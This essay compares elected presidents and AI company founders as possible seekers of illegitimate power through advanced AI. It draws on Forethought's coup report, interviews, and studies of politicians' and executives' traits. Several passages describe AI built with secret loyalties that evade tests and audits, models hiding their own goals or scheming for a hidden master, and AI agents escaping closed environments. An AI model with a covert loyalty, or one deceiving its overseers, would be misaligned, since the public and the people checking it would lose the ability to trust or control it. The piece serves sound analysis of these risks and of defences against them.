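# Elected Leaders or AI Company Founders: Who Is Likelier to Seek Power Through Advanced AI?

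## What is being compared, and what would make one of them the likelier power seeker?

An AI-enabled power seizure is the use of advanced AI to illegitimately take control of a state or of decisions that belong to it. Researchers who study this possibility worry most about heads of government and the heads of companies that build the most capable AI. Forethought, a research group that studies the arrival of advanced AI, adds senior military officials in its report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). *Position* (2026), a paper on how censors could use techniques for steering AI behaviour, similarly identifies states and model developers as the two parties able to dictate what AI systems do at scale. The stakes could be very large, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) considers an extreme case in which almost all global power ends up with one country, company or person.

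Presidents and chief executives have not usually competed for this kind of power. A president could call on an army and a civil service, while a chief executive had products, money and lobbyists. They can be compared now because AI could replace the workers both have depended on. Large undertakings have always needed many willing people. *Extreme power concentration*, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives figures of 130,000 workers for the Manhattan Project at its peak and 1.5 million to run Amazon. Someone had to pay those people and persuade them that the work was good or at least tolerable. A would-be autocrat likewise needs soldiers and officials, who can restrain him if enough of them refuse orders, stall or talk to a newspaper. If AI systems can do the same jobs, whoever directs the systems no longer needs that consent. A company leader would have such a workforce first, in the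 company's own data centres, while a president could acquire one by putting AI into the ministries and the army.

Whether an AI system refuses orders depends on how people build it. Developers already train models to turn down some requests, and Forethought expects pressure to make government and military AI follow the law as well as the leader. But while a soldier brings his own conscience to the job, somebody has to decide an AI system's limits, and the people with the most say may be the ones those limits would restrain.

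### The AI in question

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Because that boundary moves every few months, lawmakers use stand-ins for it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI with a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains that California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and puts extra duties on developers with annual revenues above $500 million. Superintelligence goes beyond this and means AI that outperforms the best human experts by a wide margin at nearly every intellectual task, including planning and persuasion. Most of the argument about power seizures concerns superintelligence, or at least systems that beat top experts in the fields that matter for taking over a state.

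Anyone who wants to run such a system without asking permission needs its model weights, the billions of numbers, learned in training, that determine how it responds. The weights are stored as files, so a person who copies them has the model without the developer's monitoring. That person also needs computing power, because the supply of specialised chips limits how many copies of the model can run at once.

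Chips are much harder to copy than files, and few companies make or own them. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* puts Nvidia's share of the AI chip market at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC's share of the most advanced semiconductors at around 90%, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google's combined share of the world's AI computing capacity at over two-thirds. So a company may hold a frontier model's weights but rent the chips, while a government may own neither but still have legal authority over the buildings that house both.

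### Who belongs to each group

An elected incumbent is a sitting president or prime minister who won a competitive election. An AI company leader is a founder or chief executive with real control over a company that builds frontier AI.

Not everyone who leads an AI company founded it. Larry Page, who co-founded Google, handed the chief executive's job to Sundar Pichai, a long-serving manager, in 2015. A hired executive with enough authority can direct a company's AI much as a founder can, but an argument about the character of people who start companies may not apply to people who rise through them. The size of the group is also uncertain. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), at least 12 companies had frontier safety frameworks by late 2025. These documents describe how a developer plans to test its models and limit their risks. That number probably overstates how many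 companies are contenders, since a company can write a framework while well behind the leading developers.

Autocrats complicate the comparison. Xi Jinping commands a state with a large AI industry, but he never won a competitive election, so he is not an elected incumbent. Some analyses group him with elected leaders anyway. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that the US president and China's general secretary have the easiest means of seizing permanent power with AI, and that a company leader would do better to co-opt the state than to build a rival force. The essay may well be right about Xi, but that is not evidence about elected politicians. Tom Davidson, one of the Forethought report's three authors, said in an interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), that an autocratic executive starts from such a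 strong position that the first half or more of the work is already done. Including autocrats therefore raises the political group's risk, even though the risk from elected leaders is unchanged.

The terms for what these people might do come from political science. A coup is an abrupt and illegal transfer of power. In the military version that Davidson described to AXRP, senior officers take key buildings, announce over the radio that they have won, and count on nobody contradicting them. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a head of state who holds office legally fills the courts and the legislature with loyalists and changes the law to give the executive more power, until no effective check remains. Often no one can name the day it happened. Davidson's example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the twentieth century and which most observers considered authoritarian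 by 2020.

Democratic backsliding is the gradual weakening of courts, legislatures, elections and the press by an elected government. If nothing stops it, backsliding ends in an executive coup. 80,000 Hours regards a slide into dictatorship as rare, and coups in mature democracies as rarer still. A corporate coup is a seizure of power by the leader of a private company, in this case using the company's AI. Such a leader would start with no legal authority over anyone outside the firm.

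### Three claims that people run together

Calling AI founders more dangerous than politicians, or the reverse, could mean that one group wants power more, is more likely to try to seize it, or is more likely to succeed. The evidence for each claim is different.

A person can want power badly without ever breaking a rule to get it. Davidson made this distinction when AXRP's host pressed him on the likelihood of a coup. He thought it quite likely that chief executives would use their control of AI to marginally increase their own influence, but he was much less sure that one of them would take an egregious step, such as having the company build AI that secretly served its chief executive.

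Whether someone tries to seize power depends on circumstances as well as ambition. Forethought suggests that many powerful people may be opportunists who would consider it only if they had a clear chance. If so, a moderately ambitious person with an easy opportunity could be more likely to act than a megalomaniac with none.

Success in taking power depends on means and opposition, and character matters less. One sceptical comment on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, is only about the chance of success, so one could accept it and still believe that the chief executive wanted to rule the world. The commenter guessed, with low confidence, that subtle manipulation by an AI loyal to the chief executive would multiply his odds of becoming de facto world dictator by ten at most, and that the odds without it were too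 small for a tenfold increase to make success likely. For example, odds of one in ten thousand would rise to at most one in a thousand.

Wanting power, trying to get it and succeeding are different things, and evidence about one is easily mistaken for evidence about another. A president's command of an army is evidence about whether an attempt would succeed, and only indirectly about whether the president would make one, so it doesn't establish that presidents are the likelier power seekers. A founder's talk of remaking civilisation is at most evidence of an appetite for power, which isn't enough to show that founders are the greater threat.

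### Multiplying the steps and adding up the people

The claims fit together as a product. For one person, over a fixed period:

chance of seizure = chance of being willing × chance of an opening × chance of success

A person is willing if they are prepared to use illegitimate means to gain power given the chance, which is narrower than wanting power. They have an opening when they control enough AI, and face weak enough opposition, for an attempt to make sense. They succeed if the attempt leaves them in control. The second factor is the chance that a willing person gets an opening, which they may be working to create, and the third is the chance that a willing person with an opening succeeds.

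The estimate for a group is the sum of its members' products. The sum is exact if at most one member can end up in control of the country during the period, and otherwise close enough if the chances are small. Davidson reasoned in roughly this way in the AXRP interview. He multiplied a couple of uncertain steps, then said that there was a company route and an executive route and that perhaps he should add them.

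The figures in the following example are invented. They illustrate the arithmetic and estimate nothing.

| | Willing | Opening | Success | Chance of seizure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One president | 10% | 30% | 50% | 1.5% |
| One company leader | 10% | 10% | 20% | 0.2% |
| Five such company leaders | | | | about 1% |
| One company leader, success doubled | 10% | 10% | 40% | 0.4% |
| Five such company leaders, success doubled | | | | about 2% |

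If the companies' chance of success is 20%, the president is ahead of all five company leaders combined. If it is really 40%, perhaps because their technical lead over the state is longer than anyone realised, the five together reach about 2% and overtake the president, although nobody in the example has become more ambitious. The tie comes at 30%. Even at 40%, the president remains the likelier individual, at 1.5% against 0.4% for each company leader.

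Under the original figures, the answer also differs by claim. The president and each company leader have the same willingness, 10%, which is the nearest thing in the formula to wanting power. Multiplying the first two columns gives the chance of an attempt, which is 3% for the president, 1% for each company leader, and about 5% for the five leaders together. The companies are therefore already the likelier source of an attempt, but the president is the likelier source of a successful one because, in the third column, his attempts succeed half the time and theirs one time in five.

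Group totals depend on who is counted. If the companies' chance of success stays at 20% but we count twelve company leaders instead of five, their total becomes 2.4%, well above the president's. That comparison would be misleading, because the seven extra companies presumably have a much smaller chance of an opening than the five leading ones. The political total also grows as more people are counted. A country may have two or three presidents over a decade, each of whom adds to the total, and including the leaders of other democracies would raise it further.

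Some seizures of power would not fit clearly into either group. *The easiest pathway to control is through executive power* describes a half-nationalised company whose leader later takes power, perhaps with a senior politician as figurehead. An analyst could reasonably count this under companies or under politicians, but counting it under both would record one event twice.

Ranking individuals and ranking groups are useful for different decisions. A legislature deciding how much military AI a president may command alone needs the figure for that one office, and a higher combined figure for five chief executives doesn't help it. A regulator dividing a fixed number of auditors between government agencies and AI companies needs the group totals and some idea of which of the three factors an audit could lower.

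## How could each of them use AI to take over, and what stands in the way?

Someone willing to seize power still needs an opportunity, and then has to succeed. In an April 2025 report for Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how AI could help with both. They start from the idea that AI could end a ruler's dependence on soldiers, officials and workers. The ruler could later use AI to replace even the allies who helped him win.

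Rulers have reason to want AI that can monitor or replace their subordinates. Gunitsky (2026) writes in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* that capable subordinates are also more dangerous to a dictator. A popular general who wins wars, for example, is well placed to start a coup. Dictators have therefore tended to hire for loyalty over talent, and have run their states worse as a result. Gunitsky and the security specialist Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help an autocrat avoid this tradeoff by letting him watch his subordinates more closely or replace them. An elected leader who wants to escape his constraints has a related problem, since many of the soldiers and officials under him put the law ahead of him.

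A plotter may need to control only a fraction of a country's forces. In his interview with AXRP, Davidson drew on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains a military coup as a contest over expectations. Soldiers don't want to fight their colleagues or end up on the losing side, so most will go along with whoever they think is about to win. A small faction can therefore succeed if it convinces the rest that it will win. Davidson thought the same could hold for military AI. If 10% of a country's military AI obeyed the plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the 10% might be enough.

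### Singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

Forethought identifies three things about advanced AI that would make a coup easier. The first is singular loyalty, where people openly build AI systems to obey one person above the law or the institution. The second is secret loyalty, where an AI system appears to serve its users while covertly serving someone else. The third is exclusive access, where a few people can use AI far more capable than anyone else's, particularly at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people and hacking.

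AI that is openly or secretly loyal is most dangerous once armies and ministries have adopted it. Exclusive access to advanced AI could be dangerous before that. Having any one of these three advantages also makes the others easier to get. A president with exclusive access to an excellent AI adviser could ask it how to get obedient systems adopted, and a chief executive whose internal AI openly obeys him would find it easier to introduce a secret loyalty into later models.

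Davidson expects a president to use singular loyalty and, if he can get it, exclusive access. A president could also try secret loyalties, but he has enough political authority to announce openly that the systems should obey him. A company leader can't do that with the AI systems in a country's army. He would have exclusive access from the start, but once his AI was working for other people, he would have to keep its loyalty to him secret.

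These advantages don't by themselves amount to a takeover. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the ways AI might cause a catastrophe, points out that concentrated power doesn't by itself establish permanent disempowerment. Anyone who predicts that outcome has to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the usual means of correcting it fail. For a coup, that means explaining what the plotter already has at each stage, whose cooperation he still needs, and what others must fail to notice.

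### The elected leader's route

An elected leader already has a legal claim to command, along with an office, a budget, supporters and, in the United States, the title of commander-in-chief. Davidson imagines the US government rushing AI into the armed forces during a period of tension with China. In this scenario, critics warn that a president could use such systems to stage a coup. The president replies that military equipment has always followed its commanders' orders and that drones have never checked the law before acting. That is true of drones, but as Forethought notes, human operators are responsible for keeping the use of today's military AI legal, and fully autonomous systems would have no operators.

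It is unclear whether the law would back the president. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, mentioned unitary executive theory, which holds that the president personally controls the whole executive branch. Davidson thought a president relying on such arguments would have a weak case, because the US Constitution's designers plainly meant to limit his control of the military. But they didn't have a robot army in mind, and Davidson wasn't confident that a line-by-line reading of the text would rule one out.

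At this point the president needs a lot of cooperation. Legislators have to pay for the systems, officials have to write the specifications, companies have to supply the AI, and judges may have to rule on it if someone sues. He has almost nothing to hide except an intention to seize power, which he may not have formed yet. Forethought points out that leaders have everyday reasons to want AI that does as they say. A president might push for obedient systems because slow or stubborn officials frustrate him, and realise only later that the systems could help him take over. Fear of someone else's coup could also serve as a justification. One commenter on Forethought's report raised the cynical possibility, without endorsing it, that leaders would respond to the danger by appointing allies to supervise the AI companies.

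Next, the government and the military have to adopt AI that obeys the president. Both already use ordinary AI. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, cite a survey in which 64% of US federal employees used AI daily or several times a week. They also report that the potential value of the Defense Department's AI contracts rose from $269 million to $4.3 billion in the year to August 2023. These figures are evidence that institutions adopt AI quickly, but they don't show that any president personally controls it.

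In the civil service, AI would mainly give a would-be autocrat more capacity. Forethought observes that governments often have legal powers they lack the staff to use, and with cheap AI labour they could enforce neglected laws selectively against their opponents. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) makes a similar point about surveillance: AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of watching a whole population, although authoritarian practices don't originate with it. Replacing officials with obedient AI would matter most in bodies such as electoral commissions, whose job is to restrain the executive. None of this requires robots or superhuman intelligence, so it could happen relatively early.

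Soldiers are a harder problem for him. Torges (2026), in *Single points of failure in military AI command*, describes how a military combines general obedience with a little room for independent judgement. A unit may question an order that doesn't fit what it sees, delay carrying out a reckless one, or refuse one that is manifestly unlawful. People down the chain of command may therefore stop a bad order, and each obedient machine that replaces a person leaves one fewer who could. Torges's early example is the "loyal wingman", in which one crewed aircraft directs a handful of autonomous drones in place of human wingmen who might have hesitated. A lead drone could later direct the others, and another system could direct several lead drones, until the only human left is the one giving orders at the top.

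Getting that far would take the cooperation of generals, procurement officials and engineers, probably with legislators and journalists watching. They are most likely to overlook which instructions take priority. In one of Forethought's scenarios, developers train military robots to follow both the law and the head of state, and nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict. The outcome of a constitutional crisis could depend on that omission, though it may look like a technicality beforehand. Davidson argued that once the robots are in service, opponents can't simply substitute their own AI, because the government controls the machines.

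If all this works, the president can ignore the checks on his power, one after another. Davidson expects him to use no more force than he needs, since he benefits from looking legitimate. When protesters gather, he orders drones to clear them away, which human soldiers might have refused to do, and people who won't cooperate lose their jobs or go to jail. By then he needs hardly anyone's cooperation. Forethought argues that strikes would lose their power if AI could do the strikers' work, and that a state funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens prosperous, as often happens in countries that live off oil or minerals. The president only has to hide how far he means to go, so that each step looks like an isolated dispute.

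Davidson thought singular loyalty could be enough for all of this without a brilliant AI strategist, because the obvious strategy is to get the military robots to obey you. He was much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without singular loyalty. A president with exclusive access would probably use it first to get loyal systems adopted. The route's weakness is that it starts in public, and early on the president depends on people who can still refuse.

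### The company leader's route

A company leader already has access to the AI. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that the most advanced systems will first be used inside the companies that develop them. Companies may never release some of these systems, because using their best AI to speed up their own research can put them further ahead of rivals. When Stix and colleagues wrote, this internal use appeared to be ungoverned, and they warned that a company could accumulate power without anyone outside detecting it.

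A year later, in April 2026, Anthropic developed Claude Mythos and restricted access to it because it considered the model too dangerous for public release. *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that the model made some routes to a coup more plausible, mainly because a smaller group could now cause targeted disruption. Restricting access at this stage can leave the best AI in the hands of a few people, whether the motive is responsible or sinister.

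Employees of AI companies, not just their chief executives, have generally been able to use the strongest models, often months before the public and with fewer safety restrictions. Forethought expects companies to start limiting who can use dangerous capabilities, though a chief executive may be able to demand an exemption. It also expects fewer researchers to need access once AI does the research. Until then, the chief executive depends on a large staff who talk to friends and to people at other companies. Davidson remarked that asking them all to keep quiet about a coup would backfire. A coup would also require outsiders to remain unaware of how capable the internal model was and what its privileged users were doing with it. As of April 2025, Forethought found no requirement for companies to publish the capabilities of models they used only internally.

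To extend his power beyond the company, a founder needs AI that other people trust but that secretly serves him. He has authority over the people and machines that train it. Few of those people would have to help him, but everyone who could notice the hidden loyalty would have to miss it or stay silent. Davidson thought that the staff who shape a model's behaviour and the staff who test it would both matter, which is one reason he wants companies to keep the two groups' work separate. Forethought also recommends that independent auditors check models, training data and code for hidden loyalties.

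A hidden loyalty also has to stay secret after the model is released. Davidson pointed out that somebody could devise a better test five years later and find the loyalty in a stored copy. Customers run their own tests, some employees have tools for deeper analysis, and training leaves records. In 2025 he thought a hidden loyalty would be very hard to get away with because AI systems were still so erratic. In 2026 Banerjee and Aarne reached a similar view of the most sophisticated kind, in which a model schemes for whoever it secretly serves across many different situations. They judged that existing models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency to do this, but might acquire them in the near future. They also considered four defenses, ranging from securing the infrastructure to monitoring AI in use, and found all of them significantly underdeveloped.

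The company leader then has to wait for governments to adopt his AI, or equipment it designed. They want his product, but he also needs the trust of ministries, defence contractors and armed forces. Very few people in them would knowingly help him, and they must all fail to notice the AI's loyalty to him until he uses it. Forethought doubts that careful vetting by the military would be enough, because the tampering could have happened much earlier, inside the company. If that company were far ahead of its rivals, perhaps nobody else would have the expertise to find it.

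Filan asked why arms manufacturers don't use their weapons to stage coups. Davidson replied that weapons need soldiers, who are committed to the rule of law, and that governments buy from several manufacturers, who would all have to collude. Autonomous weapons would remove the need for soldiers, and having several manufacturers would offer little protection if one company's AI designed most of the arsenal. To guard against this, governments can insist on buying from rival AI developers, and Davidson suggested pairing systems so that one company's AI controls a robot and another's can shut it down.

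A company leader might try to take over without the state's trust. Forethought considers whether he could hack military robots already in service, or use a vast automated industry to make his own weapons. In its example, a chief executive turns his industry to weapons when the government tries to break up his company. Neither plan would require a hidden loyalty, but he would need a technical lead so large that the armed forces could neither keep him out nor respond in time. That would take even more capable AI than a hidden loyalty would.

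### Comparing the hurdles

Davidson compared the two routes in the August 2025 interview. Exclusive access is easier for a company, which has it by default, whereas a president would have to intervene substantially in how companies develop their AI. Spreading loyal AI through the rest of society is harder for a company, because the loyalty has to be secret and very difficult to detect. Nobody may know until quite late whether that is feasible, and a chief executive's advisers might keep telling him that somebody would probably find out. A president acts openly and claims a legitimate reason for each step, so there is no secret to uncover. Davidson saw points "on both sides of the ledger" and didn't say which route was more likely.

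A failed attempt would also probably hurt a president less than a chief executive. A president who loses an argument over who commands the military's AI is still president and can try again in the next crisis. A chief executive caught making the company's AI secretly loyal to them would presumably lose the company and face prosecution. Two people who want power equally could therefore reasonably make different choices, and an opportunist would find the president's gamble much more attractive.

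Incentives inside the military also favour the president. Torges looks for remedies in the control of nuclear weapons, where a few people have long commanded overwhelming force. Nuclear states authenticate orders, limit how much of the force a single breach can reach, and check the orders themselves, for instance by requiring a second person's consent or letting subordinates refuse illegal ones. Torges expects commanders to support authentication and containment, which protect their own control, and to resist checks on their orders, which usually can't be introduced without their agreement. A military that followed these incentives would be well defended against infiltration by a company leader but poorly defended against its own commander-in-chief.

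Davidson has further doubts about the company route. He expects hundreds of specialised AI systems to control hundreds of kinds of military equipment, rather than one general-purpose model controlling every drone and tank. The company's AI would have to help design these systems so that they all ultimately answered to the same few people. Contractors would review the designs, using their own staff or other AI. The armed forces already worry that China will try to seize control of their equipment, and may suspect Chinese spies inside the AI companies, so they have reasons to look for tampering even if they don't suspect the chief executives. Davidson thinks the task might be impossible, and that it would be hard to tell in advance.

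The AI might also not be loyal to the plotter. Filan argued that a model that can hide its loyalty to a chief executive from everyone else can also hide its own goals from the chief executive. He thought that even a one-in-twenty chance of handing the world to a machine should put off heads of AI companies, who already have comfortable lives. Davidson was unconvinced, because the company would have its own tests to rely on, and if it had already decided to release the model at that level of risk, making the model loyal to one man might not add much risk. But he conceded that a plotter would want to push his AI into the military faster than his rivals did. A company leader who worried about losing control of his AI would therefore have an extra reason to hold back.

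A president also risks being displaced by his own AI. Davidson thought a president would be unwise to give a robot army to AI he knew to be unreliable. If the AI merely seemed loyal, however, he might go ahead, and his coup could succeed before it displaced him. So doubts about AI's loyalty protect the public only if the plotter shares them. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run, because such states rely on loyalty, sacrifice and honour, which AI systems lack. Rulers also can't punish an AI agent as they would a person, and they would have to deal with growing numbers of citizens who had lost their jobs to AI. This seems a better argument about keeping power than about taking it, since a regime that collapsed after ten years would still have ended a democracy.

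### Where the argument is weakest

Everything so far assumes AI far more capable than any that existed in April 2025, as Forethought acknowledges. These systems would outperform top experts and control robots able to replace soldiers. Forethought cites researchers and industry leaders who thought this plausible within five or ten years. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives a reason to expect rapid change. Human research effort worldwide grows by less than 5% a year, while the total amount of thinking AI can do has been growing more than 500 times as fast. If this continues once AI rivals human researchers, the paper argues, a century of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

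The same paper predicts that the acceleration will be uneven, greatest in fields like mathematics and computer science, where reasoning or simulation can take researchers a long way, and smaller where experiments are slow or expensive. Similarly, Davidson expected AI to become good at strategic planning later than at coding, because a program can be checked immediately, while a political plan has to play out in a complicated society before anyone knows whether it worked.

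This unevenness probably helps the president first. AI doesn't have to be superhuman to help with surveillance or selective enforcement, and a government can adopt it one office at a time. A privately built army, or a loyalty that survives years of expert testing, would take far more advanced AI.

The most practical objection to the argument concerns the military. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) accepts that AI agents have begun to escape the closed environments in which developers run them and to hack companies, as in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. But he doubts that they could go on to seize military force. The US military has more than two million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, and it generally keeps its equipment guarded and offline, with people operating it. As a junior commander, Steckler was responsible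 for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones and other equipment. He says AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. The drones now described as AI-enabled mostly have human pilots, run on narrow AI and need people to launch them.

Steckler doesn't expect this to change quickly either. The Defense Department, for example, used eight-inch floppy disks in its nuclear command systems until 2019. Steckler thinks each obstacle could be overcome, but a takeover would have to overcome all of them, which is less likely than overcoming any one. Davidson's rough estimate of a 10% risk for the United States rests on the same kind of reasoning.

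Steckler is writing about AI that acts on its own, but most of his obstacles also apply to a person using AI. They are worse for a company leader, who can't take over an automated force until the military has built one. A president can order the military to automate, though he can't make it happen fast. He may also need only a small part of an automated force, if Singh is right that a small faction can win and if much of the dismantling of checks takes place in offices and courts. War could shorten the delay for either of them. Torges argues that once an adversary automates its forces, a country can be forced to do the same, and Forethought expects governments at war, or afraid of war, to deploy systems with less scrutiny.

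The argument also depends on the plotter's opponents having worse AI, or less control over the AI that matters. Filan asked why other people wouldn't use powerful AI to stop him. A company leader would rely on exclusive access, so competition threatens his whole plan. If two or three companies have similar models, they can inspect one another's for hidden loyalties, and no government has to depend on one supplier. Competition does less to restrain a president whose advantage is political, because he decides how the state's AI behaves even if his opponents have equally good AI of their own. Davidson thought a president dealing with several companies might find it easier to demand AI without guardrails, because each company would be in a weak position to refuse.

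Centralising the development of advanced AI in a single national project would change this balance. The president could gain the exclusive access he lacks, and the person running the project would gain a path into the military. One of Forethought's scenarios ends with the project's director ordering robots to surround the White House. With no comparable developer left, outsiders would struggle to check the project's AI for secret loyalties, and the government would depend on one supplier. Davidson thought a project carefully designed to reduce the risk of a coup could be safer than leaving the companies as lightly constrained as they were in 2025, and that several well-regulated companies would be safer still.

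## Do politics and technology companies select different kinds of people?

Presidents and AI company leaders both come through long competitions that most people never enter. If one of those competitions favoured people who break rules to gain power, we should give its winners a higher figure for willingness. That would be a selection pressure, which is anything that makes some kinds of people more likely than others to reach a position.

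A politician has to get past a party, a campaign and the voters, and how much each matters depends on the country. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) explains that local parties in Sweden draw up their own ballots for council elections, and that even candidates who campaign for personal votes mostly spend less than $600. Of the members of parliament elected in 2010, 72% had previously been elected to a municipal council. This route gives colleagues years to notice someone they don't trust. An American presidential candidate has to raise a great deal of money and win primaries in which party officials have little say, so success depends more on how the candidate comes across to strangers.

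The founder of an AI company has to persuade investors long before the company has much to sell, show results early enough to raise a larger sum, and keep researchers from leaving for rivals. Investors care mostly about whether the company will win. A company that falls behind can lose its staff and funding, so the founders still in the lead probably include many who made enormous bets and happened to be right. Equally bold founders who were wrong are no longer prominent.

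### Two arguments about who wants the job

The best-known argument that politics favours the worst people comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek. In "Why the Worst Get on Top", a chapter of *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), he asked who would rise in a state that tried to run the whole economy to a single plan. Its leader would need a large group of people who agreed on everything important. Hayek thought educated people's opinions were too varied for that, so the group would have to form around cruder views. It could grow by taking in people with few convictions, and a common enemy would unite it better than any positive programme. Once the group was in power, people with scruples would refuse to do its ugly work, so promotion would go to those willing to do anything.

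Hayek was writing about totalitarian government. His argument is much weaker in a democracy, where rival parties compete for the same voters and nobody has to commit a crime to become a minister. It applies better once democratic backsliding has started. A president who is dismantling the courts needs helpers who don't mind, and his successor will probably be one of them. But that gives no reason to think that the president who started the backsliding was unusual among elected leaders.

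A similar argument can be made about people who choose to build superintelligence. Suppose a hundred people have the money and skill to start a company that builds it, and each decides separately whether to do so. All of them have heard that the technology might escape human control or give its owner enormous power. Those who think the danger is too great, or doubt that they are the right person to handle it, will not start one. Those who go ahead will tend to have the lowest estimates of the risk or the highest opinions of their own judgement, even if the hundred were ordinary on average. Someone that confident may also easily believe that the world would be better off with him in charge.

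Founders could have more innocent motives, though. Someone who expects a rival to build superintelligence anyway might start a company in the hope of doing it more carefully, and others may be motivated by the science or the money. The same argument also applies to anyone who runs for president of a nuclear power, since that person has decided that he should hold a job in which he could kill millions. Either choice shows confidence, which is very different from a willingness to break the law, and nobody seems to have given AI founders tests that would distinguish the two.

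### Swedish army tests

For decades the Swedish military tested nearly every young man in the country, usually at 18, so researchers can compare the results of future politicians and future chief executives from before either had any power. Conscripts took a written reasoning test, and psychologists interviewed them and scored qualities such as taking responsibility, perseverance and tolerance of stress. Both scores range from 1 to 9.

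Dal Bó and colleagues matched these results to records of more than 200,000 people who stood for office between 1982 and 2010. They found that Swedish politics attracted the more able, contrary to the prediction they were testing from economic theory, that it should attract the less able because they give up less income by entering it. The average man got 5.3 for leadership in the interview. Candidates who failed to win a council seat averaged 5.6, councillors 5.9, mayors 6.5 and members of parliament 6.8. Family background explains little of this, because the gap between elected politicians and their own brothers was 78% as large as the gap between elected politicians and the population.

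Dal Bó and colleagues also compared politicians with chief executives, using data for 2011. The test scores below cover men only.

| | Leadership score | Cognitive score | Annual earnings (kronor) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Municipal councillors | 5.8 | 5.9 | 379,000 |
| Mayors | 6.4 | 6.2 | 679,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.6 | 6.4 | 802,000 |
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 6.1 | 5.8 | 676,000 |
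| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.4 | 6.2 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.8 | 6.7 | 1,926,000 |

Mayors had the same scores as the heads of medium-sized companies and earned about two-thirds as much. Members of parliament scored below the heads of large companies, by 0.2 points for leadership and 0.3 for reasoning. Those gaps are small relative to the spread of scores, which have a standard deviation of 1.7 points for leadership and 1.9 for reasoning.

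*Are CEOs born leaders?* (Adams, Keloharju and Knüpfer, 2018) used the same military records for 1.3 million men, 26,000 of whom ran a company at some point between 2004 and 2010. The median head of a large company was in the top 17% of the population for reasoning, and in the top 5% on a combination of reasoning, the interview score and height. Such scores are not rare, since more than a hundred times as many men in management had a better combination and didn't become head of a large company in those seven years. Founders who ran their own companies scored 0.1 to 0.2 standard deviations below the chief executives of non-family companies.

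So these tests don't measure whatever makes a founder more successful than thousands of equally able people, which could be luck, connections, a taste for risk or a desire for control. The psychologists gave credit for initiative and calm, which would help a man govern a town or stage a coup, but they didn't score honesty.

The Swedish evidence may also make politicians in general look better than they are. Dal Bó and colleagues warn against extrapolating from one country, and Swedish parties do much of the choosing and appear to move abler candidates up the ballot. The researchers found signs that this selection is stronger when the office at stake is more valuable. Where a local party always appointed the mayor, the people at the top of its ballot scored 1.52 on an index of selection for leadership ability, compared with 0.95 where the party never did. A presidency is a much more valuable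 office than a mayoralty, so it may well attract abler people, and perhaps people who want power more, but the army's records don't measure desire for power.

### Narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism

Personality researchers have come closer to measuring what Hayek feared. The Dark Triad is their name for narcissism (grandiosity and a need for admiration), psychopathy (impulsiveness and a lack of remorse) and Machiavellianism (a tendency to manipulate people). In this research, the terms refer to variation within the normal range, so someone who scores high on psychopathy does not necessarily have a disorder.

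Few politicians will take a personality test for a researcher, so Alessandro Nai of the University of Amsterdam and his colleagues ask academics who study a country's politics to rate the main candidates' personalities from 0 to 4 after each election. *The peculiar personality of strongmen* (Nai and Toros, 2020) uses ratings of 157 candidates in 81 elections, from about six experts per candidate. It compares 14 leaders whom observers often describe as autocratic, including Donald Trump, Viktor Orbán and Narendra Modi, with the other 143 candidates. The 14 averaged 3.05 for psychopathy against 2.15 for the rest, 3.39 against 2.77 for narcissism, and 2.83 against 2.18 for Machiavellianism. The gaps were smaller when the comparison included only other right-wing candidates, who averaged 2.55 for psychopathy.

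This is about the closest the research comes to linking personality with attacks on democracy, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The experts knew which leaders had a reputation for bullying judges and newspapers, and may have inferred callousness from that. Nai and Toros also chose the 14 by reputation. Two of them, Matteo Salvini and Heinz-Christian Strache, had only been deputy heads of government. Emmanuel Macron, who isn't among the 14, scored above 3.5 for narcissism, as Vladimir Putin did.

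Voters don't reliably screen out candidates with dark personality traits. In an earlier set of ratings, covering 122 candidates in 55 elections, Nai found that candidates rated higher in psychopathy did better in elections, as did conscientious candidates and those open to new experience. *A scoping review of research literature* (Smith, Hachen and colleagues, 2025), on dark traits in politicians, puts the effect at a 6% higher vote share for each extra point of psychopathy. Machiavellianism made no significant difference. American surveys in the same review seem to point the other way, since voters who saw dark traits in Trump or Joe Biden liked him less, even after the researchers allowed for party. But party also affects how strongly voters see these traits in a candidate. Strong Democrats gave Trump an average of 6.5 for Machiavellianism, while strong Republicans gave him 3.8.

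Smith and colleagues reviewed 40 studies and found that 80% relied at least partly on outside raters, while politicians themselves took part in only 17.5%. Fifteen studies used one or both of two large collections of expert ratings. One is Nai's, which he and others used again in *Ripping the public apart* (2025), a study of politicians' dark traits and hostility between supporters of different parties. Bias in these collections would therefore affect much of the literature.

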